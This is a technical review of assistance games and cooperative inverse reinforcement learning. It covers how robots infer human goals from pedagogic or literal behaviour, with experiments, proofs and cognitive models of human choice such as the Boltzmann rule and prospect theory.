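In the example episode, the user wants soup, but the robot initially believes she wants salad. On the second turn, she could add spinach but waits. The literal robot plans as well as its assumptions allow but fails to infer that she wants soup. The pragmatic robot infers it, and the team completes the recipe. The user acts the same way in both cases, so the outcomes differ only because the robots interpret her actions differently.

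The literal robot assumes that the salad-maker acts as if it already knew the recipe. A salad-maker who believed that could leave the spinach to the robot, so her waiting would be only weak evidence of whether she wants any. A pedagogic salad-maker who wants spinach would rather add it herself. When she waits, the pragmatic robot takes this as evidence that she doesn't want spinach.

The robot's assumption about how often a salad-maker would wait can change which dish it makes. Suppose, for illustration, that the robot starts with a 0.2 probability that the user wants soup, and that a soup-maker always waits. If the robot thinks a salad-maker would wait half the time, seeing the user wait raises that probability to 0.33, and it carries on making salad. If it thinks a salad-maker would wait only one time in ten, the probability rises to 0.71 and it switches to soup.

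The first of those results is an example of a limit that Lazarski and Fernández Fisac found for literal robots in their block task. If the robot initially assigns probability b to the user's true goal, her move can raise that probability to at most 2b / (1 + b), which is below one half when b is below one third. In that case, a user who wants the less expected shape has no move that stops the literal robot from building the other one.

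ChefWorld also has a version with four recipes, all equally likely at the start. This table gives the share of attempts that ended with the right dish.

| How the user chooses | Literal user and literal robot (IRL) | Pedagogic user and pragmatic robot (CIRL) |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann, β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| Boltzmann, β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| Boltzmann, β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Perfectly rational | 71% | 100% |

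The size of β explains the top row. Since the right dish is worth 1 and anything else 0, the values of two actions can differ by at most 1. With β = 1, a move that guarantees the right dish is at most 2.7 times as likely as one that rules it out, and a user this erratic can neither cook nor teach reliably. With β = 5, the ratio can reach 148. By β = 2.5, the pedagogic pair does about as well as a literal pair with a perfectly rational user.

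All the users were simulated, and they matched the robot's model down to the value of β. In the table's right-hand column, the user teaches and the robot also expects her to, so the table alone cannot show which of these two changes brought the improvement.

### Planning without listing every rule

Solving these games took a great deal of computation, even in a toy kitchen, because the coordinator had to search through every possible rule for the user. Malik and colleagues found that a planner can skip this search. Planning runs backwards from the end, so when it reaches a given step, it already has candidate plans that specify how the robot will respond to each thing the user might do. The user knows her own recipe. For any such plan, the planner can therefore calculate what each action is worth to her:

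Q_H(s, a_H, plan) = expected value, from the next state, of what the plan has the robot do after a_H

Here s includes the recipe. The planner fills in the user's best action for each recipe and discards all the other rules. This also removes the circular dependence between value and belief, because an action's value to the user depends on how the robot will respond, and the plan specifies that response without the planner having to know the robot's new belief first. The researchers proved that the plan is still optimal and that the time and memory needed for each planning step fall by a factor equal to the number of rules.

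Their method also lets the planner drop the assumption that the user is perfectly rational. In place of her best action, it can use a set of probabilities:

value of a plan in state s = R(s) + γ × (sum over a_H of P(a_H | Q_H) × Q_H(s, a_H, plan))

The probabilities can follow the Boltzmann rule or any other rule that depends on the values Q_H. Fisac and colleagues used a narrower model, and Malik and colleagues point out that the earlier method, which approximated beliefs with a grid, was not guaranteed to find the best plan. The user still has to know how the robot will respond to her, because otherwise she could not work out the value of her actions.

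The gain in speed was large. These are the times needed to find the best plan with two ingredients:

| Number of recipes | Standard method | Method of Malik and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.4 seconds | 0.07 seconds |
| 3 | 395 seconds | 0.11 seconds |
| 4 | Ran out of memory | 0.16 seconds |
| 5 | Ran out of memory | 0.22 seconds |
| 6 | Ran out of memory | 0.31 seconds |

With three ingredients, the standard method had not finished after two hours, while the new one took five seconds. The same idea improved approximate planners, which trade accuracy for speed. Given an hour on a game with five ingredients, a standard approximate planner found a plan with a value of zero. The adapted version found the best possible plan for five, six and seven ingredients. One of the games solved had about 10 billion states.

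Larger games produced new examples of teaching. In one, the user wants either a sandwich, made from two portions of bread and one of meat, or a soup, made from one of bread, one of meat and two of tomatoes. The robot begins by preparing meat. A pedagogic user who wants soup then prepares tomatoes, the only ingredient not in the sandwich. If she wants a sandwich, she does nothing. Waiting wastes a turn, but preparing an ingredient would be more likely to confuse the robot, which knows that she would have prepared tomatoes if she wanted soup. Waiting meant soup in ChefWorld but rules it out here, because the meaning of an action, or of doing nothing, depends on what the user would have done if she wanted something else.

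### Who supplies the benefit

Malik and colleagues also paired users with robots that had the wrong model of them, which separates the two changes that the ChefWorld table combines. The game had three ingredients and four recipes, and the figures are again the share of attempts that produced the right dish. The column headings "rational" and "noisy" describe the user the robot assumed.

| Simulated user | Pragmatic robot, rational | Pragmatic robot, noisy | Literal robot, rational | Literal robot, noisy |
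|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic, rational | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| Pedagogic, noisy | 96% | 97% | 97% | 75% |
| Literal, rational | 74% | 69% | 70% | 67% |
| Literal, noisy | 36% | 41% | 38% | 48% |

In this game, most of the benefit came from the user's teaching, which improved results with every robot. The robot's own assumptions mattered much less. With pedagogic users, a literal robot that took its user to be rational did as well as the pragmatic robots, so a robot could benefit from teaching without expecting it. Only the literal robot that expected noise fell behind. A likely reason is that many teaching moves also make sense on a literal reading. If only one recipe contains tomatoes, making tomatoes identifies it whether or not the user meant to teach.

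This weakens the case for pragmatic robots somewhat, but it doesn't contradict the soup-or-salad episode, where the user's actions were the same and only the pragmatic robot interpreted them correctly. Expecting to be taught seems to help most when the user communicates by not doing something, or by choosing between actions that are equally good for the task. It can also lower the success rate. With noisy literal users, a robot with the right model succeeded 48 per cent of the time, compared with 36 to 41 per cent for the pragmatic robots. All these users were simulated, and the paper's only test with people was a pilot study with 12 participants.

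### What remained too large

The problem remains hard even without the user's rules. Planning in a POMDP is PSPACE-complete, so with every known method, computing time grows very rapidly with problem size in the hardest cases. Malik and colleagues removed the factor that grows with the number of recipes, but the number of possible robot plans still grows rapidly with the number of actions and steps. Their exact method worked much better with extra recipes than with extra ingredients. In a second test, a person and a Mars rover took turns steering across a five-by-five grid with four rocks to sample. When each turn lasted two moves, finding a plan took up to two hours.

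Eight years later, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac still describe planning over beliefs as too slow to do while a robot is working. They found a class of games that doesn't require it. In these games, every goal must have its own teaching action, and taking that action must not reduce the team's reward. The user's goal then becomes clear in one step, one round of reasoning about each other gives the best behaviour for the rest of the game, and computing time grows only in proportion to the number of goals and actions. The block-building task meets these conditions, at least for a perfectly rational user. The paperclip game does not, because the user with θ = 0.52 has to give up 0.04 of reward to make her goal clear, and three actions are too few to identify every value of θ.

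Another simplification replaces one long game with many short ones. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026), by Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, studies a user and an assistant who meet repeatedly. Each round, the user has a new objective and acts once, the assistant responds once, and both see the reward. Even in this setting, with five actions each and ten objectives, there are about 30 billion pairs of policies. The paper gives the first learning methods for such games that provably run in a reasonable time. Over many rounds, the average reward approaches at least 63 per cent of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. The paper also proves that no efficient method can guarantee a higher share, unless a widely held assumption in complexity theory is false.

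Ananthakrishnan and colleagues treat coordination as a separate problem because the user and the assistant must learn compatible policies without anyone programming both. In their solution, the user rarely changes her policy, so the assistant has time to adapt. The process can be faster if both sides agree beforehand on a code that lets the user announce each change. But the guarantee holds only if the user follows the prescribed method, which a cook is unlikely to do. The guarantee also doesn't cover long tasks with a single lasting objective, such as making one dinner together. Laidlaw and colleagues handled much longer tasks and far more goals in Minecraft, but their human model does not account for what the robot believes.

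## Whether people teach in the way the robot expects

The simulated users taught because they were programmed to. A pragmatic robot in a real kitchen depends on people teaching without being instructed to, and in roughly the way its model predicts. Fisac and colleagues adapted that model from psychology experiments in which people chose examples for other people.

### What people choose when they teach

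Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, describe a teacher who wants a learner to arrive at an idea h and can show the learner various examples d. She picks each example with probability

P(d | h) ∝ (learner's belief in h after seeing d)^α

α sets how strongly the teacher favours the most helpful examples. At zero, she picks at random among all the true examples. The researchers kept α at 1 throughout rather than fitting it to their participants. The learner assumes that the teacher chooses this way, and their two rules together have the kind of fixed-point solution that a pragmatic robot relies on.

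In one experiment, eighteen students acted as teachers. They saw a rectangle on a board and marked two points for a learner who would have to guess where the rectangle was. Every point inside the rectangle is a true example, but two points in opposite corners show its size and position. Adjusted for area, 87 per cent of the points the students placed inside the rectangle were in its corners, and 97 per cent of the points they placed outside were close to its edge.

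People's choices matched the model less closely in another task. Twenty-eight students looked at 27 lines of different lengths and chose three to show someone what the lines were like. The model's predicted choice was one short, one medium and one long line, whereas a random draw would usually give three medium ones. Nearly half of the students made the predicted choice. In a third task, 30 students showed a learner how three variables affected one another by choosing which two to switch on. The pattern of their choices correlated with the model's predictions at 0.94 to 0.97.

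Fisac and colleagues cite this work as evidence that people are good at finding the fixed points. The teachers' results support that claim better than the learners' results. Learners who believed a teacher had chosen two points inside a rectangle drew a rectangle with those points near its corners, as the model predicts. When one point was inside and the other outside, only learners who had just played the teacher did this, and the rest tended to do the opposite. In a kitchen, the robot is the learner, but the user still has to imagine how it will interpret her.

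These teachers also had an easier job than a cook does. They only had to teach, they lost nothing by giving examples, and there was no real learner whose beliefs they could misjudge.

### Showing and doing

*Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) came closer to the robot's situation, because its participants taught through actions that also earned points. In the paper's example of preparing a chicken, someone cooking for herself works as efficiently as she can while keeping the raw meat away from other food, whereas someone showing a beginner makes sure the beginner sees her wash her hands.

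In the first experiment, 59 people moved across a small grid to one of three goals. Some only had to reach the goal. Others had to show a partner where it was, and earned a bonus that depended on how well the partner then did. For two of the goals, one route made the destination clearer than the other. People who were showing a partner took the clearer route an average of 1.82 times out of three, compared with 1.05 for people who were doing the task alone. Those showing a partner also swerved more often on the way to the third goal, which the researchers' model had not predicted.

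The second experiment, with 58 people, used a grid of coloured tiles. Orange, purple and cyan tiles could each be safe or lose the participant two points, which makes eight possible reward functions. The participants knew which colours were safe. One group just walked to the goal. The other group knew that someone would watch their route and then cross a different grid, and that this person's points would count towards their own bonus.

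| Average behaviour | Doing | Showing |
|---|---|---|
| Variety of coloured tiles visited (entropy) | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| Share of visits to coloured tiles, after the first | 82% | 87% |
| Returns to a tile already visited | 0.10 | 1.38 |

Some of the showing group walked in loops over safe tiles, which didn't help them reach the goal but gave observers a good deal of information about the tiles. Ho and colleagues then gave both groups' routes to a standard IRL algorithm, which doesn't account for people trying to teach. It recovered the true rewards more accurately from the showing group's routes.

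People do change their behaviour to teach, and even a literal learner benefits. But the showing group was told to teach and had a financial incentive to do it well. Teaching also required little sacrifice, since looping over safe tiles only took extra time, and the two groups earned about the same number of points. The experiment didn't test whether people would teach unasked while trying to get dinner ready.

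### Which mistake is worse

Some users will teach and others won't, and the robot may not know which kind of user it has. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, asked whether it is worse for the robot to take a teacher literally or to treat someone as a teacher when she isn't one.

In their example, a robot watches a person walk to a destination and has to work out whether walking on the grass is allowed. If it is, a literal person is equally likely to take the grass or the pavement, while a pedagogic person always takes the grass to show that it is allowed. Suppose the robot starts from even odds and sees someone take the pavement. A literal robot becomes two-thirds sure that the grass is off limits, and a pragmatic robot becomes certain. The literal robot is less sure than it should be if the person is pedagogic, because such a person takes the pavement only when the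 grass is off limits. If the person is literal, the pragmatic robot is wrong in one case out of three.

Milli and Dragan proved that the ranking holds in any game with a shared payoff. Let H₀ be a literal user and H₁ a pedagogic one who teaches with a literal robot in mind. Let R₀ be a literal robot and R₁ a pragmatic one, and let U be the payoff they share, which can be either reward or the accuracy of the robot's inference. The proof takes three lines:

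1. U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀), because the pragmatic robot is the best reply to a pedagogic user.
2. U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀), because a pedagogic user does at least as well with a literal robot as she would by ignoring it.
3. U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁), because the literal robot is the best reply to a literal user.

Lines 2 and 3 give U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁), so a literal robot with a pedagogic user never does worse than a pragmatic robot with a literal user. This requires only that the user's teaching leave the team no worse off, even if she teaches imperfectly.

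This does not tell a designer which robot to build, because she chooses the robot and not the user. Line 1 favours the pragmatic robot and line 3 the literal one. The block-building task of Lazarski and Fernández Fisac shows how the choice can come out. A block at the side is the only good first move for one target shape, while the other shape can start with a block at the side or on top. Suppose that people want the first shape one time in five, that the robot knows this, and that nobody makes slips. The success rates are then:

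| | Literal user | Pedagogic user |
|---|---|---|
| Literal robot | 80% | 80% |
| Pragmatic robot | 60% | 100% |

The literal robot always builds the more popular shape, so it is right 80 per cent of the time. The pragmatic robot takes a first block at the side to mean that the user wants the less popular shape. This is right if the user is teaching, but a literal user who wants the more popular shape starts at the side half the time, and the robot then builds the wrong one.

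The pragmatic robot has both the best and the worst result in the table. By Milli and Dragan's ranking, no pairing can beat a pragmatic robot with a pedagogic user or do worse than a pragmatic robot with a literal one. The literal robot therefore has the better worst case, but in this example the pragmatic robot does better on average if more than half of users teach. That threshold depends on the numbers. In the cooking simulations of Malik and colleagues, a pragmatic robot that expected noise scored 22 percentage points higher than its literal counterpart with noisy pedagogic users and 7 lower with noisy literal ones, so it would do better on average if more than about a quarter of users taught.

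### The test on people's demonstrations

The proof assumes that each robot responds optimally to its user. A real robot responds to a model of its user, and that model may be wrong. Milli and Dragan therefore tested both robots on the demonstrations from the coloured-tile experiment, for which Ho and colleagues had recruited 60 people. Each robot began by assigning equal probability to the eight possible reward functions, then observed a demonstration and picked the one it rated most likely.

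The literal robot assumed that people followed the Boltzmann rule. The pragmatic robot assumed that people also received a bonus each time a step raised a literal robot's belief in the correct answer. Both models used settings that Ho's group had picked, in later work, to match these same demonstrations.

As the proof predicts, the pragmatic robot did significantly worse with people who were just doing the task than the literal robot did with people who were teaching. But the literal robot also did slightly better than the pragmatic one when people were trying to teach, which contradicts line 1. That difference was not statistically significant, so it doesn't show that literal robots are better with teachers, but the pragmatic robot had no measurable advantage. The conditions should have suited it, because people were told to teach and had money at stake, and the robot's model of them came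 from their own data.

When Milli and Dragan replaced the people with simulated users who followed the teaching model exactly, the pragmatic robot performed best, as expected. Its trouble with real teachers therefore came from how they differ from the model.

Not everyone who tries to teach behaves as the teaching model predicts. Of the people who were just doing the task, 89.7 per cent fitted the literal model better than the teaching model, but only 70.0 per cent of those told to teach fitted the teaching model better. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population with that mix, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell to 90 per cent, while the literal robot's hardly changed.

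They also tried a model in which each person switches between teaching and simply acting from one step to the next. The best single estimate was that people teach on half of their steps and simply act on the other half. When all simulated users behaved this way, the pragmatic robot was still right 97 per cent of the time. When each simulated user had the mixing rate that best fitted one real person, accuracy again fell to 90 per cent. Individuals tended either to teach on most steps or to simply act on most steps, so the average described few of them well.

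This variation explains a loss of only about ten percentage points. A pragmatic robot that was right 90 per cent of the time would still have beaten the literal robot, but with the real demonstrations it didn't. People must also depart from the model in ways that nobody has identified, perhaps like the swerves in Ho's first experiment. A pragmatic robot is probably more sensitive to such departures because it draws conclusions from what a person leaves out. If a teacher forgets to step on an orange tile, the robot takes this as a sign that orange is dangerous.

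### How a better prediction can give a worse inference

Milli and Dragan tried to improve the pragmatic robot's inferences by giving it a more accurate model, in which people mix teaching with simply acting. The inferences did not improve, even though this model predicted the demonstrations far better than models in which people only teach or only act.

To show how this can happen, they constructed a small example with two objectives, three actions and nine observations. In kitchen terms, nine cooks make their first move:

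| First move | Cooks who want soup | Cooks who want salad |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch a saucepan | 2 | 0 |
| Chop tomatoes | 1 | 2 |
| Chop spinach | 0 | 4 |

Two human models give the same probabilities for soup-makers, 2/3 for fetching a saucepan and 1/3 for chopping tomatoes. For salad-makers, Model 1 gives the observed probabilities of 1/3 for tomatoes and 2/3 for spinach, while Model 2 reverses them.

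A model's predictive likelihood is the product of the probabilities it gives to the nine moves, given what each cook wants. Model 1 has a likelihood of (2/3)⁶ × (1/3)³, or 64/19,683. Model 2 has a likelihood of (2/3)⁴ × (1/3)⁵, or 16/19,683. Model 1 therefore predicts the moves better, with four times the likelihood of Model 2.

The inferential likelihood instead measures how well a model identifies the dish from the cook's move. It is the product of the probabilities that the robot gives to the right dish after seeing each move, starting from even odds. A saucepan or spinach identifies the dish with certainty under both models, so only the three cooks who chop tomatoes affect the result. Under Model 1, tomatoes are equally likely for both dishes, so the robot gives the right dish a probability of 1/2 each time, and the product is 1/8, or 0.125. Under Model 2, the robot gives salad a probability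 of 2/3 after seeing tomatoes. Two of the three cooks are making salad and one is not, so the product is 1/3 × (2/3)² = 4/27, or about 0.148. (The paper prints the last exponent as 3 instead of 2, but its own data give 4/27.) Model 2 is therefore better at inferring the dish, even though it is worse at predicting the cooks' moves.

The example depends on a second error, which is that the robot starts from even odds although six of the nine cooks want salad. Model 2's mistake about tomatoes happens to compensate for this. If the robot started with the true odds of two to one, Model 1, the accurate model, would score higher, with 4/27 (about 0.148) against 16/125 (0.128) for Model 2. A designer who improves the human model without checking the robot's starting beliefs can therefore make the robot's inferences worse.

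The same thing can happen when the starting beliefs are right, if both models are imperfect and one predicts better because it is more accurate about details unrelated to the dish, such as which hand holds the knife.

Milli and Dragan suggest choosing models for their inferential likelihood instead. This is harder to compute, because the score for each objective depends on what the model predicts for all the others. It also requires data from people whose objectives the researchers already know.

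### Estimating how much each person teaches

A defender of pragmatic robots can reply that the robot need not assume everyone teaches. Shafto and colleagues had already suggested estimating α separately for each teacher from the examples she gives. A robot that did this would interpret examples from a person with a low α almost literally.

Milli and Dragan describe their mixture test as an answer to this idea, and report that it made no difference. But the robot results they plot use the same mixing rate for everybody, while their own analysis shows how much individuals differ. Their test is evidence against a better average model of teaching, but much weaker evidence against a model of one familiar user, whom a household robot could watch for months.

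The model of teaching could also be too shallow. Wang and colleagues class the work of Ho's group with methods that stop after one or two rounds of "I think that you think" instead of continuing until further rounds change nothing. Stopping early can change what a listener infers. For example, when someone says "two of the apples are red", listeners usually take her to mean exactly two. In Wang and colleagues' model, a listener who reasons all the way reaches that reading with certainty, while one who stops after a single round has, on average, a one-half chance of inferring the right number. Language is a practised convention, though, and people may not reason as deeply about which tile to step on.

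Another option is to learn how people teach from records of their teaching. *Pedagogical learning* (2017) had people teach regular expressions, which are rules for matching text, by giving positive and negative examples. Helpful examples came in clusters, and the researchers used these clusters to add reasoning about teachers to an existing learning algorithm, as a proof of concept. A robot that learned this way would still expect to be taught, but its expectations about how people teach would come from what teachers did.

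### Giving the user a way to be understood

In a different reply to Milli and Dragan, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac accept that a pragmatic robot may be more sensitive than a literal one to errors about whether its user is teaching, but argue that it also responds more to what she does, even when its model of her is wrong. In the block-building example, a person who wants the less popular shape cannot get it with the literal robot, while with the pragmatic robot she can get either shape through her first move. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call a robot corrigible if its user can steer it in this way.

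Success rates alone do not show this advantage. The literal robot succeeds 80 per cent of the time, but a fifth of its users always fail, while any user of the pragmatic robot could succeed if she knew which first move to make. If she wants the popular shape and sees no difference between the two moves, the robot will misunderstand her half the time until she learns which one to use. The argument is therefore strongest for a robot that people use often and whose mistakes do little harm and are easy to notice.

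### Making robots easier to teach

Milli and Dragan instead take their results as a reason to help people teach, perhaps by building simpler robots that are easier to teach, because a more pragmatic robot needs fragile assumptions about people. Recent studies of people who teach robots show why people might need this help.

*Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics* (Dallas, Dallas and Louie, 2026) reviewed 20 studies of people teaching robots. In several of them, the robot was not learning but following a script that made it look responsive. People still changed their demonstrations, exaggerated their movements and adjusted their timing. This supports the claim that people extend their teaching habits to robots, but it undermines the assumption that they know what the robot believes, because they judged its learning by its gaze and movements. Teachers may also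 miss real learning, since a robot may update its beliefs at every step before its behaviour visibly changes.

People also use more kinds of signal than the pragmatic robot's model includes. *Teaching is a Process* (2026) sorts people's statements about how to teach a robot into five groups, including praise and punishment, corrections, and demonstrations. Sometimes the teacher only watches, either to let the robot become more independent or to test what it has learned. A robot like the one in ChefWorld, which takes waiting as a hint about the recipe, would misread a cook who was waiting to see how well it did.

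The strongest evidence that people can learn to teach robots comes from Sun, Zhu and Howard (2026), in *Training Humans to Teach Robots*. Their robot arm copied recorded actions and did not infer objectives. The researchers first used simulation to find out what kind of demonstrations such a robot needs. When all 30 demonstrations of a grasp followed a similar path, with the same grip and timing, the robot succeeded 87.5 per cent of the time. When any of these varied, it succeeded at most 10 per cent of the time, even though every demonstration had completed the task.

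Twenty novices then taught a real robot arm. Ten practised with a headset that displayed a corridor for the hand, the right grip and a speed limit. The other ten practised just as much without these cues. Everyone then recorded new demonstrations without help, and the researchers trained a separate policy on each person's set. The table shows how often the robot succeeded.

| Task | Taught by trained people | Taught by untrained people |
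|---|---|---|
| Lifting a prism, before practice | 14% | 17% |
| Lifting a prism, after practice | 75% | 15% |
| Lifting a cube, before practice | 22% | 22% |
| Lifting a cube, after practice | 91% | 25% |
| Placing two objects in a bowl in order | 55% | 0% |
| Reaching round an obstacle, two months later | 48.5% | 24.5% |
| Picking up fruit, two months later | 84.6% | 45.6% |

Practice alone barely helped the untrained group, even though all of their demonstrations completed the task. Another ten novices received live warnings about speed and collisions while recording, but did little better, at 20 per cent on the prism and 27 per cent on the cube. The trained group kept its advantage for two months without a refresher, and the advantage carried over to objects they had not practised with.

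The study had only ten people per group and one type of robot, and experts had decided in advance what good teaching looked like. It also cannot show whether a robot that infers objectives should take its users literally. But it suggests that good teaching depends on the learner. Ho's participants taught a human observer by adding variety, with detours and loops over different colours. The robot arm learned best from demonstrations that resembled one another, so detours and loops might well have made it learn less well, although the study did not test this.

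## What cognitive models supply to robot design

Designers can narrow the gap between a robot's model of people and its actual users by training the users or by improving the model. Engineers sometimes ask cognitive scientists for the latest model of human behaviour that they can plug into their systems. As Ho and Griffiths (2021) explain in *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*, no such model exists, but psychology has many partial ones.

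They sort these into forward models, which predict what a person will do from what she wants and believes, and inverse models, which infer her wants and beliefs from what she does. A robot can get an inverse model by applying Bayes' rule to a forward one, as in the soup-or-salad example. People also infer wants and beliefs from actions, including a robot's actions, and a model of how they do it helps a designer predict what a user will think the robot is doing.

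A forward model should be accurate and should work in situations nobody has studied. Theories of choice have tended to sacrifice one for the other. The theory that people maximise expected reward applies in any situation, since a designer needs to know only what each outcome is worth to the person, but people often violate it. The biases that psychologists have catalogued since the 1970s describe behaviour in particular situations well, but a designer can't use the catalogue to predict which bias will matter in a new one.

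The table lists the main models that could help a robot's designer and the highest of the four validation grades each has reached in tests with people.

| Model | Assumption about people | Design decision | Highest grade so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann rule | Better actions are exponentially more likely | How to infer objectives from actions | Recovery of a known objective |
| Prospect theory | People distort rewards and probabilities | How to predict the user's next move | Better results with a robot (ten people) |
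| Limited attention | People plan with only part of the scene in mind | How to infer objectives from actions | Laboratory tasks |
| Limited foresight | People look a few steps ahead, and how far varies | How to predict the user's next move | Fit to behaviour in the task (simulators) |
| Decision heuristics | People simplify each fact before comparing options | How to infer objectives from choices | Fit to behaviour in the task (no robot) |
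| Bayesian theory of mind | People explain actions by the goals that would make them sensible | How to make the robot's motion readable | Laboratory tasks |
| Confidence-aware prediction | Any of the above may fail | When to distrust the human model | Better results, with recorded people and a simulated robot |

### Where the Boltzmann rule works and where it fails

The Boltzmann rule, the most common forward model in robotics, works well when the options are distinct and one is clearly better. Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020), in *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, asked 30 people online whether they would stop or accelerate at a yellow light. When one option had a much higher expected reward, they chose it in 93 per cent of trials. A robot using the rule can also recover objectives from real behaviour, as Milli and Dragan's literal robot did in the coloured-tile test.

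The rule predicts choices poorly when some options are near-duplicates. If a cook could equally well use a bowl or a pan, the rule assigns each a probability of one half. Adding two more pans to the shelf lowers the bowl's probability to one quarter, although the cook has no new reason to avoid it.

*LESS is More* tested this with routes around an obstacle. When people could choose between one good route on the left and its mirror image on the right, 47.5 per cent went left. A second group of 37 people had the same two routes and two more on the right. The Boltzmann rule predicted that only 23 per cent would now go left, but 41 per cent did. The paper's corrected rule divides each route's weight by the amount of similar competition it has:

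P(route) ∝ exp(reward of the route) / (total similarity of all routes to this one)

This treats the three routes on the right as roughly one option, so its prediction stayed at 47.5 per cent. The difference between that and the observed 41 per cent could easily be due to chance, while the Boltzmann prediction differed significantly from the observed figure.

The problem is worse for robot arms, which can follow endless slight variations of the same path. A robot that uses the Boltzmann rule learns too little from a demonstration that resembles many other possible paths, and too much from an unusual one. In simulations, each rule gave better inferences when the simulated people followed it.

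The researchers also had twelve people guide a real arm as it carried a coffee mug. A robot cannot compare a demonstration with every possible path, so it uses a sample of paths. The corrected rule gave more consistent conclusions from one small sample to the next when the robot learned from one person's demonstration of keeping the mug away from a laptop, but the Boltzmann rule was more consistent when the robot learned from all twelve people at once. Nobody knew the participants' exact objectives, so the test could not show which rule was more accurate.

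### Risk and prospect theory

With two options, the Boltzmann rule never gives the worse one a probability above one half, because β is never negative. It therefore cannot describe cases where most people choose the option with the lower expected reward.

Prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky developed in the 1970s, can do so. It replaces rewards and probabilities with the way people perceive them. Kwon and colleagues used a later version with these formulas:

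perceived value of a gain of size r = r^a

perceived value of a loss of size r = −λ × r^b

perceived weight of a probability p = p^c / (p^c + (1 − p)^c)^(1/c)

If a is below 1, the difference between $100 and $130 feels smaller than the difference between nothing and $30. If λ is above 1, losses count for more than gains. If c is well below 1, small probabilities seem larger than they are, and large ones seem smaller. The robot multiplies perceived values by perceived weights, adds them up, and puts the total into the Boltzmann rule in place of the expected reward. (When an option has several possible gains or losses, the weights take a slightly more complicated form.)

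People offered a choice between a certain $100 and an 80 per cent chance of $130 tend to take the certain $100, even though the gamble is worth $104 on average. With the values that Tversky and Kahneman estimated for a typical person in 1992 (a = 0.88 and c = 0.61), the certain $100 has a perceived value of 57.5 and the gamble 44.0, so the theory correctly predicts that people will take the $100.

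In the yellow-light study, participants imagined returning a rental car. Running a red light would cost them $500, while stopping would make them late and incur a smaller fine. Most chose to stop, whether the chance of the light turning red was 95 per cent or 5 per cent. At 95 per cent, stopping was the better choice, and both models fitted equally well. At 5 per cent, accelerating had the higher expected reward, and only prospect theory could match the majority's choice to stop.

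However, the researchers compared the two models on the same answers they had used to fit them. Prospect theory has more adjustable parameters and becomes the Boltzmann rule when a, b, c and λ all equal 1, so it was almost certain to fit at least as well.

A more informative test had a person and a real robot arm stack cups into a tower together. A stable tower earned 20 points. An unstable one earned 105 points but fell 80 per cent of the time, so it was worth 21 points on average. Ten people practised with the robot, then built one tower with it using each human model. They chose the stable tower in 75 per cent of trials. With the Boltzmann model, the arm predicted the unstable tower and often reached for the cup that the person wanted. With prospect theory, it predicted the stable tower, the pair finished sooner, and the arm travelled a shorter distance. People also rated the work with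 the prospect theory robot as more efficient, though their preference for it fell just short of statistical significance.

This is the only model in the table that has improved results for people working with a real robot, but prospect theory contributed less to the improvement than it seems. With the typical parameter values from 1992, the theory wrongly predicts that people will choose the unstable tower. It treats a 20 per cent chance as 26 per cent, which gives the unstable tower a perceived value of 15.7 and the stable one 14.0. The robot correctly predicted the stable tower because the researchers had fitted the model to people's choices in this task. A one-line rule that people prefer a sure thing would have made the same prediction. The robot also has to know the rewards and probabilities that its user faces, which it seldom will in a kitchen.

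Even for simple gambles, some models predict people's choices more accurately than prospect theory does. Ho and Griffiths describe a data set of people's choices for more than 10,000 pairs of gambles. A neural network with no psychological theory built in predicted these choices better than any existing theory. A model that combined several classic theories did equally well with much less data.

### Limited attention

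The models so far assume that thinking takes no time or effort. Resource rationality assumes instead that people make good use of limited time, memory and attention. It can explain some seemingly odd behavior as a sensible way to save effort. For instance, people choosing between three snacks look longest at the ones they like most. Ho and Griffiths cite a model that explains this by treating each glance as a noisy measurement of how good a snack is. Looking again is useful only for snacks that might turn out to be the best.

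The same idea applies to planning. A driver who wants to overtake has to think about the car ahead and the car in the passing lane, but can ignore one parked at the roadside. A resource-rational driver picks the mental picture C, a set of objects to keep in mind, that has the highest net value:

value of C = (expected reward from acting on C) − (number of objects in C)

*People construct simplified mental representations to plan* (2021) tested this idea with mazes. The researchers registered their predictions in advance, and the model explained which obstacles people were aware of and could later recall.

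Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, add habits of attention. Someone who learned to drive in North Dakota may look for ice automatically, while someone from southern California may overlook it. A number λ for each type of object (unrelated to the λ in prospect theory) describes how strongly a driver tends to notice it. The probability of a mental picture then depends on its value and on these habits:

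P(C | λ) ∝ exp(value of C + bias towards C given λ)

To estimate λ, the robot considers each mental picture the driver might have had, works out how likely her driving would be if she had planned with it, and averages:

P(driving | λ) = sum over all C of P(driving | C) × P(C | λ)

It then picks the λ that makes the observed driving most likely.

The researchers used a small grid world to show how standard inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) can misinterpret a driver's behaviour. Driving on ice carries no penalty in itself, but the car has a 40 per cent chance of slipping sideways, possibly into a traffic cone or a parked car. A simulated driver who tends to overlook ice drives straight across it. Standard IRL assumes she knows about the ice, so it must infer that she likes driving on it or is erratic.

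Banerjee and colleagues gave the IRL method the true rewards and let it add a bonus for driving on ice and another for driving on ice between cones. It could also adjust how random and how short-sighted the driver was. The best fit was poor. The original driver crossed two icy patches about equally often, but the fitted driver crossed the first, mostly avoided the second and sometimes failed to reach the destination. The researchers tried only two bonuses, so this doesn't prove that no reward function would work. A bonus that could vary for every position and move would probably have reproduced the driving more closely, but it would still represent an oversight as a preference, and a car that pursued such a reward to help its driver would steer her onto the ice.

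Attention-aware planning recovered most of the biases of 1,000 simulated drivers in this world. It did best with cones and ice and worst with parked cars, probably because hitting a parked car was penalized so heavily that nearly every driver attended to them regardless of her habits. The method also worked in ten traffic scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a collection of recorded real traffic. In those scenes, the researchers simulated inattention by hiding vehicles from a trained driving program. Estimating each simulated driver's biases took about 12 minutes of driving.

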